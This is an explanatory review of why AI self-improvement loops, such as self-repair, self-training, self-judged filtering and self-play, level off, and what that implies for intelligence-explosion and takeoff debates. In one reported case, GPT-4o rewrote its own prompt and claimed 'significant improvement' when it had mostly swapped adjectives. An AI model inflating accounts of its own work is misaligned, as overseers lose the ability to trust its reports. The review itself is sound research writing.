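# Plateaus in small AI self-improvement loops as evidence about the returns to AI research

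## What a self-improvement loop is, and what its plateau might show

A self-improvement loop is a procedure that uses an AI system's output to improve that system, or its successor, over repeated rounds. For example, a language model drafts a program, then revises it using the error message. In another loop, a model works through a large set of maths problems, and its developers train it further on the correct solutions. The literature is large and recent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026.

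In such loops, the early rounds tend to bring most of the gain, later rounds bring less, and eventually the measured score hardly changes. This last stage is a plateau, which may or may not be at the loop's ceiling, the highest level it could reach with any number of rounds.

The shape matters because of an argument from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". His argument requires better AI to do better research, which then produces better AI. How far this goes depends on the strength of the feedback. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that the explosion may not come if ideas grow harder to find or if the process runs short of an essential input, such as computing power. Researchers can watch a version of this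 feedback round by round in small loops, which level off. This raises the question of whether the feedback in AI research is too weak for an intelligence explosion.

### The four parts of a loop

Describing a loop requires specifying what it changes, what finds the change (the improver), what judges whether the change is good (the verifier), and what new information enters the system.

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tests a loop that is close to the simplest possible. Seven language models wrote short Python programs for two standard sets of exercises, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP Sanitized (257 problems), and a computer ran each program against tests. When a program failed, the model received the problem, its previous attempt and the error message, and wrote a new version, up to four times. The improver is the model, the verifier is the test suite, and the new information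 is the error message. The loop changes only a single answer, while the model's weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed. Every model gained, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP, and the first two repair rounds produced 76 to 95% of the gain.

Models improve much less when the loop has no tests or error messages. In an experiment from *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), a model revised its own answers up to five times with no outside check, and the passes after the first added little or no information. Showing it another model's answers did not sustain the gains either, although the two models erred differently on about 30% of the questions. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes a purer case, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote its own prompt and the loop included no test of how it then behaved. About 30% of the distinct words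 were new in each version, yet behaviour did not measurably change. Version 50 came with a claim of "significant improvement" in empathy and cultural insight, but the edit consisted mostly of swapped adjectives and section labels.

A loop can make some gains without outside help. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) had small models write several answers to each maths problem, score those answers themselves, and train on the highest-scoring ones. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, improved from 30.3% to 45.1% on the MATH problems it trained on. The model was better at judging answers than at writing them, and training narrowed that gap by improving its writing.

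This makes a loop's headline gain harder to interpret. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) proposes reporting two numbers for every self-improvement result, one for what the loop amplified and one for what it imported. The experiment by Sun and colleagues allows a rough split. When they added a limited supply of solutions from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, Phi-4-mini reached 46.2% on average, so about 15 points came from amplification and one from the import. For Llama-3.2-3B, from Meta, the same import added over three points on MATH but lowered the score on the easier GSM8K problems by slightly under one point. Outside information helps when its source is much better at the task than the model in the loop. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-V3 itself scored only about 91%, and Llama had already reached nearly 89% without it.

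### Loops sorted by what they change

The field uses similar names (self-refine, self-reward, self-play, self-evolve) for procedures that have little in common. It is more useful to classify loops by what they change, because that determines where the gain ends up.

| What changes | Example | What judges the change | Where the gain ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer | Repairing a program from its error messages | A test suite | In that one answer |
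| The model's weights | STaR: a model writes out its reasoning, trains on the reasoning that reached the right answer, and repeats | Known answers | In the model |
| The scaffold, the software around a model | Darwin Gödel Machine: a coding agent that edits its own code and keeps an archive of versions | Coding benchmarks | In the agent's code |
| The training code | AlphaEvolve: a Google agent that has found faster matrix-multiplication routines for AI computing | An automatic score for each program | In the cost of building later models |
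| The improver itself | Gödel machine: Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself | A formal proof that the rewrite helps | In the ability to improve again |

The rows overlap. STaR trains the same model that writes the reasoning, so each round starts with a somewhat better writer. In *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) analyse this feedback, in which a better model gets more of its answers past the verifier and so gives the next round more training data. Improvement still saturates in their mathematical analysis. The loop doesn't change the rest of the improver, which a person wrote: the choice of problems, the filter and the training method. Agents that edit their own code come closer to the bottom row, but according to Chen and colleagues, the part that evolves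 in practice is almost always a single sandboxed component, checked against a fixed benchmark.

Gains levelled off in more than one loop. *ImProver 2* (2026) repeatedly trained a model on its own filtered rewrites of formal mathematical proofs. Most of the improvement came in the first two or three rounds, and later rounds stalled or went backwards. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) let OpenAI models such as GPT-5 mini accumulate experience during use. On AIME 25, a set of competition maths problems, the average gain was 16.7% over the first twenty iterations and 2.2% over the next thirty.

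### The arithmetic of rounds

Suppose the first round gains g points and every later round gains a fixed fraction q of the round before. The gains are g, gq, gq² and so on, and when q is below 1 they add up to

$$g + gq + gq^2 + \dots = \frac{g}{1-q}.$$

If the first round gains 10 points and q = 0.5, the next three rounds gain 5, 2.5 and 1.25. The total after four rounds is 18.75 points, and it will never pass 20. With q = 0.9 the limit is 100 points, but four rounds gain only about 34. With q = 1 each round adds another 10 points for as long as the loop runs, and with q above 1 the gains grow. When q is near 1, a small difference in its value determines whether the total has a limit, and a few rounds may not be enough to tell whether it does.

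Some real loops come close to this pattern. On MBPP, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and inexpensive Google model in Arimbur's test, gained 23.0, 5.0, 1.6 and 0.4 points in successive repair rounds. Each gain is roughly a quarter of the last. A ratio of exactly a quarter would give a total of 23.0/(1 − 0.25), or 30.7 points, and the model gained 30.0. This is the tidiest case in the data. Llama 4 Maverick's gains were less regular, at 13.6, 3.1, 3.1 and 0.8 points, and on a set of this size 0.4 points is a single problem. Sun and colleagues found a smoother version in their training loop, where the model's uncertainty about its own answers fell exponentially towards a limit over ten rounds. On such a curve, each round's drop is a fixed fraction of the one before. But a model can become surer of its answers without getting more of them right.

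q rises if the improver gets better from one round to the next, and falls as the remaining improvements get harder to find. Only the second effect is possible in the repair loop, because the model never changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed 64% of its initial failures in the first repair round. In the next three rounds it fixed 38%, 20% and 6% of the failures left from the previous round, because the easy mistakes had been fixed first. These results describe one unchanging model on a list of exercises, and don't measure what a better improver would have done.

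Counting rounds also leaves out how long each one takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, stresses this timing. If q = 1, the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, then an unlimited number of rounds, and so an unlimited gain, fits into two years. If rounds never get shorter, growth may still be faster than exponential, but it cannot become infinite by any fixed date. If q is below 1, shorter rounds only make the loop reach the same ceiling sooner.

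### Recursive self-improvement, takeoff and returns

Good's idea is now usually called recursive self-improvement, but people use the phrase for different things. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, has published a note by two of its researchers on the confusion. Everyone means some feedback from what models can do to how fast models improve. Some writers count any such feedback, while others require it to be strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth. Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, argues for a still narrower sense, taken from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI rewrites the algorithm it is running on.

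The most useful definition for a question about plateaus comes from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), where a self-improvement loop is one in which improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for making further ones. People, AI agents and computers can share that work, so no single program has to rewrite itself. A higher score alone is not enough, so the repair loop does not qualify. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), following Yudkowsky, makes the same distinction between a growing capacity to improve and better performance on a task.

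The takeoff debate is about how abruptly such a process would run. Fast takeoff is the view that AI will pass from roughly human level to far beyond it within days to months; Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 of "weeks or hours". Slow takeoff is the view that the change will be continuous, with visible and growing effects beforehand, though it may still take only a few years. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave slow takeoff a testable form, predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year (quoted in Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth in economic history. How self-improvement is defined also matters to this debate. Lermen thinks an AI that understood and edited its own workings would very likely bring a fast takeoff, whereas AI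 systems that do ordinary research on models they cannot see into would improve more slowly.

Much of the disagreement is about the returns to research, meaning the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research work ever put into it doubles. If that number is several, each generation of AI researchers makes the next much more productive, but if it is a small fraction of one, even a very large automated workforce soon makes little progress.

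### Three answers to test

Plateaus may simply show that the returns to AI research are weak. On this reading, a small loop works like AI research as a whole. Improvements do feed back into further improvement, but each yields less than the one before, so a bigger loop would plateau too. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, illustrates weak returns with a factory that has production costs of $10 million a year and spends $5 million on a process that is 3% more efficient. The factory saves $300,000 a year and needs over sixteen years to recover the investment, so its research never funds a spiral of more research. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* attributes the losses to frictions in building models, including the narrowness of the research that AI can automate.

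Some evidence for weak returns comes from outside small loops. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would speed itself up, even with no growth in staff or computing power, if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a combined measure of model ability) made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual figure at about 9%, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, but they call the calculation rough and say the return has been rising. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is more favourable to an explosion, arguing that the evidence suggests feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Small loops would add useful evidence only if their q is related to the q of a process in which the improver gets better.

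A different answer is that we should expect plateaus below some threshold of capability, above which each improvement enables another at least as large. Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 that true recursive self-improvement would appear only after an AI had reached significant general intelligence. If he was right, weak systems will level off whether or not an intelligence explosion lies ahead. People who expect a slow takeoff also expect weak systems to add little at first, so plateaus in these systems are little evidence for either view.

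The plateaus may instead reflect how researchers set up the experiments, in which case they say little about the returns to AI research either way. *Better, Faster* (2026) trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters on its own answers and tested it on medical exam questions. With two standard recipes, STaR and ReST-EM, accuracy rose and then fell over five rounds. The authors suspected that the model was overfitting to problems it found easy, so they changed the recipe to collect more of the hard ones. The same model then improved in all five rounds, though by smaller amounts, which the authors read as a sign of an upper bound. Five rounds are few from which to infer a bound, and the main experiments ran for only three because computing power was limited. The recipe caused at least the earlier decline. If changing the training data moves a plateau, that plateau doesn't measure the returns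 to AI research. It would be much harder to blame the setup for a plateau that persisted despite better data, better verifiers and stronger improvers.

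## Training a model on answers it has filtered itself

Developers usually put a loop's gains into a model's weights by repeating a short procedure. The model writes many answers to each problem in a large set, a verifier scores them, and the developers train the model on the best-scoring answers. The retrained model then writes the answers for the next round. All the training answers come from the model itself, so a round mostly makes it more likely to give answers it could already give sometimes. How far the model can improve this way depends largely on how well the verifier separates good answers from bad ones.

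### STaR and ReST-EM

The best-known early versions used known answers as the verifier. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and showed it a few examples of written-out reasoning. The model then wrote out its own reasoning for thousands of training questions, and the researchers kept the reasoning only when it ended in the right answer. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, rose from 36.6% to 68.8%.

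This loop stops improving the model when the model stops solving new training questions, because a question it never gets right adds nothing to the training data. Zelikman and colleagues partly overcame this limit by giving the model the right answer as a hint, asking for reasoning that led to it, and training on that reasoning with the hint removed. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose further, to 72.5%, but on the school maths problems of GSM8K the hint added only 0.6 points. The older GPT-2 could not start the loop, even on arithmetic, because a model needs some right answers of its own to learn from.

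More attempts per question also help. Liu and colleagues prove that the guaranteed gain from one round grows with the number of questions and the number of attempts at each. But when Zelikman and colleagues made the sampling more random to get more variety, the model more often reached the right answer by bad reasoning, and training on that reasoning made the model worse.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, ran a similar loop, ReST-EM, on Google's larger PaLM 2 models. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH problems, and the researchers kept at most ten correct ones per problem so that easy problems would not dominate. For each APPS programming problem, the model wrote 64 solutions, which the researchers checked with test cases. Gains on MATH were small after the first round, and on APPS the second round lowered the test score. Scores on the training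 problems kept rising steadily, which points to overfitting, and APPS had only 2,342 training problems. On MATH, later rounds still helped more than sampling more solutions in a single round. One round with three times as many solutions reached 40.3%, against 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three.

Both loops use information from outside the model. When a model makes 32 attempts at a hard problem, the difficulty is identifying which are correct, and the answer key does this for it. So these results can't show how far a model could get on its own judgement.

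### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, proposed a way to measure what that judgement is worth. Let f be the model that writes the answers and J(f) their average quality, which for maths problems is the share that are correct. A verifier g gives each answer a score û, and a rule w turns the score into a weight. In the simplest case the weight is 1 for answers above a cut-off and 0 for the rest. Writing f[w(û)] for the answers of f after this weighting, the generation-verification gap is

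$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f).$$

In self-improvement, f and g are the same model.

Suppose a model gets 40 out of 100 answers right, and the verifier accepts 33 of the right answers and 27 of the wrong ones. Of the 60 accepted answers, 55% are right, so the gap between their accuracy and the model's is 15 points. If retraining works perfectly, the new model will be right 55% of the time, and any flaw in the retraining will lower that figure.

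Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gap on each problem by the room left for improvement. If the model in the example is equally good at every problem, its relative gap is 15/60, or 25%. A model that goes from 90% to 92.5% has the same relative gap, although it gained only 2.5 points.

The result of the second round depends on the kind of mistakes the verifier makes. If they are random, so that it always accepts 82.5% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, the model's accuracy rises from 55% after the first round to 69% and then 80%, and keeps climbing towards 100%. If the verifier always gives the same answer the same verdict, the first round has already removed every answer the verifier rejects. The second filter then accepts every answer, so the gap is zero even though 45% of the answers are still wrong.

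### What the measurements found

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models (models not yet tuned into assistants) from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 answers to every test problem in GSM8K and MATH, then judged each one. The researchers compared three ways of judging: labelling an answer correct or incorrect, writing a short justification before the verdict, and picking winners in a knockout tournament between answers.

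The researchers report that the smallest models could not improve themselves, and that filtering their own answers produced no gain under nearly every way of judging them. The GSM8K results are less clear-cut. The smallest Qwen-1.5 model fits this description, but the smallest Qwen-2 model gained 4.6 points when the filter kept its top-rated 30% of answers, lost 6.6 points under one fixed cut-off, and gained less than a point when it had to justify its verdicts. A safer conclusion is that very small models are unreliable at judging their own answers.

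The gap depends on the task as well as the model. On trivia questions it was below one point at every model size, presumably because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles most models had no useful gap, but the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model had a gap of 17 points, even though it solved only 8.8% of the puzzles.

The researchers ran repeated rounds on four Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds on GSM8K and within four on MATH, and it closed about as fast in the larger models as in the smaller ones. In the first round, the two smaller models gained more than the filter could account for. They had learnt to give their answers in the required format, which would look like better reasoning in a plain accuracy score.

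The answers also became less varied, as measured by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Over the rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, so it was right more often on the first try but no longer found some right answers that it used to find occasionally. When Song and colleagues repeated the loop with true answers as the verifier, the decline at large k disappeared, but it returned when the 72-billion-parameter model was the judge. Retraining alone therefore doesn't explain the decline. The judge probably causes it by accepting wrong answers, which crowd out rare right ones.

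The relative gap grew with the computing power used in pre-training, provided the method of judging answers was stable. Each tenfold increase in compute added about the same amount to the gap. Among Qwen-1.5 models that scored answers after writing a justification, the relative gap was 3% at 1.8 billion parameters and 15% at 72 billion. The trend had exceptions, since the 7-billion model did worse than the 4-billion one, and it did not appear in the Qwen models tuned to follow instructions.

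### Why larger models gain more but stop as soon

Larger models have more to gain from filtering, but they run out of gains after the same number of rounds. The series g + gq + gq² + … shows how both can be true. More pre-training raises g, the first gain, but leaves q, the ratio of each gain to the one before it, about the same. With q = 0.2, a first gain of 3 points leads to a total of 3.75, and a first gain of 15 points leads to a total of 18.75. Both loops have made over 99% of their gains after three rounds. Pre-training raises the ceiling on the total gain, but the loop does no pre-training, so it can't raise the ceiling this way itself.

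Larger models also seem to make consistent mistakes as judges. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models judge each answer 64 times, and the bigger models' verdicts on most answers hardly varied. This is close to the case above in which the verifier always gives an answer the same verdict. A bigger model wrongly accepts fewer answers, but it will probably accept the same ones again in the next round.

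The theory from Sun and colleagues gives q a more definite meaning. They treat the model as a solver, which writes answers, and a verifier, which picks the best of several. Both improve at a rate that depends on the distance between them:

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E.$$

Here U_s is the model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers, U_v its uncertainty about the ones it picked, and E a quantity that grows with the gap between them. The constants α and β set how fast each uncertainty falls. If the gap starts at G₀ and closes completely, the solver's total improvement works out as

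$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\,G_0 = \frac{G_0}{1-\beta/\alpha}.$$

This is the formula for the sum of the rounds, with G₀ as the first gain and β/α as q. So q is how much the model improves at judging for each unit it improves at solving. If judging improves half as fast as solving, the total gain is twice the starting gap. If judging improved as fast as solving, the total gain would have no limit. Sun and colleagues assume that judging improves more slowly. Their experiments fit that assumption for the models they trained, but the equations don't show that it holds for every model.

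### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly confirmed the plateau and narrowed down its causes. A gap can exist even when the model doesn't explicitly judge its answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports a positive gap on three test sets when the verifier picks the model's most common answer. Such signals can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which creates other problems.

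The most informative experiment comes from a Google paper, *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026). It used logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. Each puzzle has one correct solution, and the puzzles get harder as the number of people grows. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, judged each of its answers several times and was then trained to prefer those it judged right with high confidence over those it judged wrong with high confidence. Its accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7% after one round, 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three. These are the best results in each round, and some other confidence cut-offs lowered the score.

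The researchers then replaced the third round with one that used the true solutions, keeping the model, the puzzles and the basic training method the same, and accuracy reached 52.6%. The model could still gain about nine points from a better verifier when self-judged training had nearly stopped helping. The plateau was therefore not the limit of what the model could learn, and it is weak evidence of how hard further improvement was to find.

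Qi and colleagues also found that the gains depended strongly on model size. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma improved only from 7.8% to 8.4%. The 12-billion-parameter version, which criticised and revised its answers over several turns, reached 52.8%, compared with 53.6% with true solutions. On this task, a moderately larger model was almost as useful a judge as the answer key. On other reasoning tests the gains were modest, and some scores fell.

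A good verifier does not remove the plateau, though. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) describes a loop in which a model wrote programs that a computer could check automatically. Pass@8 rose by 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second on an easier set of tasks, and by 5.1 and then 2.8 on a harder set. All four independent training runs slowed down. Yet the answers became more varied, with the average number of distinct working programs per solved task rising from 2.79 to 4.05. The gains therefore shrank without the loss of variety that Song and colleagues had suggested might cause saturation. *ImProver 2* attributes the slowdown in its proof-rewriting loop to the model having already absorbed the most common and most useful rewrites.

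It is harder to establish whether these loops ever teach a model something it could not do before. *Phantom Gains* (2026) compares self-training with training on an outside teacher's solutions, using problems that the starting model rarely or never solved. Self-trained models solved zero to two of these problems per run, while models trained on the teacher's solutions solved eight to eleven. The starting model could already solve, given enough attempts, every problem that the self-trained models newly solved on the first try. The evidence for this last finding is thin, because according to the paper only nine of about four hundred problems could have produced a different result.

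Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, can rise without the model gaining a new ability. Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM improved pass@k at every k they tried, usually most at k = 1. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 5% to 20% per attempt, its pass@8 on that problem goes from 34% to 83%, even though the model could already solve it. To show a new ability, the trained model would have to solve problems on which the starting model fails even after a very large number of attempts.

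### Model collapse and fresh data

Without a useful filter, these loops can make a model worse instead of just ceasing to improve it. This decline, called model collapse, happens when a model trains on its own output round after round. Part of it is due to chance in sampling. Something that appears in one text out of a thousand has about a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a thousand texts. If it is absent, the next model is less likely to produce it, and such losses add up over the rounds. The model's errors also go into the training data.

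Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested whether this also happens to capable models. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models whose original training text is public. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens (word fragments) of ordinary text, starting either from nothing or from a few words of real text, and then trained on that text. In every setting, the average score on six standard tests was lower after three rounds than at the start. The smaller model's average fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, and the larger model's from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Both models also got worse at predicting real text.

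To check whether their training settings were to blame, the researchers trained the same models on a billion tokens of real text instead. The 7-billion-parameter model improved to 60.6 and the 13-billion-parameter model stayed at 65.3, so the self-written text was the likely cause. They found no consistent link between the variety of that text and the test scores, but its quality did get worse. When GPT-4o compared samples, it picked real text over the 7-billion-parameter model's unprompted writing 86% of the time in the first round and 98% in the third.

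Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the gains from successful self-improvement probably come from human-designed pipelines that "inject external intelligence", not from the model refining itself. This is partly right. People choose the problems, write the judging prompts and set the cut-offs, and in STaR and ReST-EM they also supply the answers. But the study did not test a successful pipeline. Its only filter sorted text by how predictable the model found it, which is no guide to whether the text is correct, and the researchers tried it for only one round, on the smaller model. In the loops that Song, Sun and Qi and their colleagues ran, the model itself made the judgments, and accuracy still rose. Human design made those judgments usable but did not supply the information in them.

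The better a filter catches errors, the better it protects against collapse. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the model stopped losing rare correct answers when the filter used true labels, and kept losing them when it used a stronger but fallible judge. The amount of training per round also matters. In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026), a model labelled speech recordings and then trained on its own labels. With fifty passes over the data per round, its score for labelling emphasis fell from about 0.45 to 0.24 in one setting, whereas ten passes per round kept the labels much more stable. STaR and ReST-EM add another safeguard by retraining the original model each round instead of the latest one. When Singh and colleagues compared these two options on programming problems, scores on the training task were similar, but the model retrained from the original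 did substantially better on a different set of problems.

Fresh data works by restoring what the model's own output has lost, or by correcting verdicts that the model keeps getting wrong. Its timing seems to matter little. Sun and colleagues found that a limited supply of outside data led to about the same final performance whether they used it early or late. Similarly, in the puzzle experiment, Gemma 3 4B reached 53.2% when the round with true solutions came second and 52.6% when it came third.

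## Self-play and self-made tasks

A model that trains on a fixed list of problems, as in STaR, eventually runs out of ones it can learn from. Self-play avoids this by making the difficulty rise as the learner improves. In a two-player game, the learner plays a copy of itself, so every improvement also strengthens the opponent and the games stay close. Outside games, one model can write problems for another to solve. Both kinds of loop have plateaued, but at very different levels of performance.

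### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from the rules alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero.

AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the result, v. Before each move, a search uses these outputs to explore many continuations, and arrives at its own move probabilities, π, which are usually better than the network's. At the end of the game, the rules give the true result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

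$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term pulls the predicted result towards the true one, the second pulls the network's moves towards those the search preferred, and the third keeps the weights small. A better network makes the next search stronger, which produces better moves to train on. The improver therefore gets better every round, and the verifier never makes a mistake.

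Starting from random play, AlphaZero overtook the champion shogi program Elmo in under two hours and the champion chess program Stockfish in four hours. In Go, it took eight hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol in 2016. These times are short partly because 5,000 of Google's AI chips were generating games.

The curves then flattened. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after 300,000 training steps and trained for another 400,000. In a 100-game match, the final version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. That is a lead of about 100 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time. Part of the flattening comes from chess itself. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the ratings of strong players, and that experts believe perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

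Self-play had more room for improvement in Go. AlphaGo Lee had a rating of 3,739, and AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 after 40 days of training, according to a summary of the paper *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). Google DeepMind (2017) puts AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world's top-ranked player, at about 4,800. The 40-day run used both a larger network and more training than an earlier three-day run, so these ratings don't show how much each contributed. More search after training also helped. AlphaZero's rating rose faster with extra thinking time than Stockfish's or Elmo's did, although it examined only 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

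### A proposer and a solver

Most tasks for language models have no opponent, so SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, used the model's own previous version as one. The new version learned to tell human-written answers from its predecessor's, which trained it to write more like humans. Once the two kinds of answer look the same, the model has nothing left to learn, so the quality of the human answers limits how much it can improve.

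Two loops from 2025 dispensed with human answers by having a model write its own problems. In Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), *R-Zero*, the proposer and the solver start as copies of the same base model. The proposer writes maths questions and the solver answers each one ten times. If p̂ is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the proposer's reward is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

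The reward is 1 when five of the ten attempts agree, 0.4 when eight agree, and 0 when all ten agree. The researchers subtract a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch.

After a few training steps, the proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the researchers keep those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The solver trains on these, with its most common answer treated as correct. The old questions then become easier for the solver, so the proposer has to write harder ones to earn the same reward. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows this happening in a similar loop, where the solver's score dropped sharply each time a new set of questions was introduced.

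Questions of medium difficulty are useful because the training method compares different attempts at the same question. If every attempt earns the same reward, the comparison provides no training signal. A right-or-wrong reward has variance p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate, so the variance is 0.25 when the solver succeeds half the time and 0.09 when it succeeds 90% of the time. But p̂ measures how much the solver's answers agree, so it can be high even when the answers are wrong.

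*Absolute Zero* (2025) avoids this weakness by checking the answers with a computer. The model writes a short Python program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. The solver then has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program from examples. The computer rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different results when run twice.

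The gains grew with model size. Average scores on coding and maths tests rose by 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 coding model, 10.2 for the 7-billion version and 13.2 for the 14-billion version. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model appeared to level off, while the other two were still improving after 200 training steps. Ordinary training might also have brought out some of this ability. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of its general 7-billion-parameter model scores 6.9 points above the base version on the same tests, without any self-play.

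### Gains round by round

Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters that averaged 42.6 on seven maths tests before training. Its average rose to 48.1 after one round, 48.4 after two and 49.1 after three, then fell to 46.5 after the fourth. Training on questions from an untrained proposer raised the average to 45.0, so training the proposer accounted for only part of the gain. The scores of a model with 0.6 billion parameters began to fall after one round.

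Two papers tried to keep the loop going. *R-Diverse* (Li, He et al., 2026) penalised questions that resembled any from earlier rounds. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) introduced R-Quest, which rejects flawed or repetitive questions. Two of its authors had worked on R-Zero. Both teams reran R-Zero on the same 4-billion-parameter model for comparison.

| Loop | Score before training | Rounds run | Best score | What happened at the end |
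|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, original run | 42.6 | 4 | 49.1 in round 3 | Fell to 46.5 |
| R-Zero, rerun in *R-Diverse* | 42.6 | 5 | 49.1 in round 3 | Fell to 42.9 |
| R-Zero, rerun in *Questioning the Questions* | 46.2 | 10 | 49.1 in round 3 | Fell to 34.6 |
| R-Diverse | 42.6 | 5 | 52.6 in round 5 | Still rising |
| R-Quest | 46.2 | 10 | 51.9 in round 10 | Nearly flat |

The size of the gain depends heavily on how researchers test the untrained model. R-Zero peaks at 49.1 in every run, but the untrained model scores 42.6 in two papers and 46.2 in the third, so the loop's gain is 6.5 points in the first two and 2.9 in the third. R-Diverse's advantage over R-Zero is also less certain than the table suggests. It was 3.5 points in the paper that introduced R-Diverse, but 0.7 when Li, Huang and colleagues ran their own comparison.

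R-Quest prevented the collapse and went ten rounds without a decline, which is an advance on R-Zero, but its gains still levelled off. Its best score in the first five rounds was 51.6, and five more rounds raised that by only 0.3 points. It had already passed R-Zero's peak after round one, so at least half of its total gain had come by then.

### Why the gains stop

The decline in R-Zero comes partly from the solver's labels getting less accurate as the questions get harder. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the labels on 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, and the share that were correct fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. The solver from round one answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third's, so the questions did get harder.

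Yet wrong labels don't fully explain when the decline begins. In a separate check using Google's Gemini, the 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still at its peak with 49% correct. Huang and colleagues concluded that something else contributed, perhaps a form of model collapse. Their comparison doesn't rule out that a larger model simply tolerates more wrong labels.

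Li, Huang and colleagues found that many of the questions had no correct answer because they contradicted themselves or left out necessary information. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, they found that the share of questions classified as valid fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. Among questions that passed R-Zero's filter, only about 28% were classified as valid by round five. Huang and colleagues had expected the filter to remove ambiguous questions. But a solver's answers disagree on broken questions as well as on hard ones, so a reward for disagreement favours both.

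To test whether the broken questions did harm, the researchers trained two copies of the model on matched sets of 1,273 questions. The sets shared 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original set and repaired by GPT-5.6 Sol in the other. The copy trained on the repaired set scored 49.9, while the copy trained on the original set scored 46.5, hardly better than with no training. This is good evidence that invalid questions were a cause of the decline, although the repairs also brought in some of the judgement of a much stronger model.

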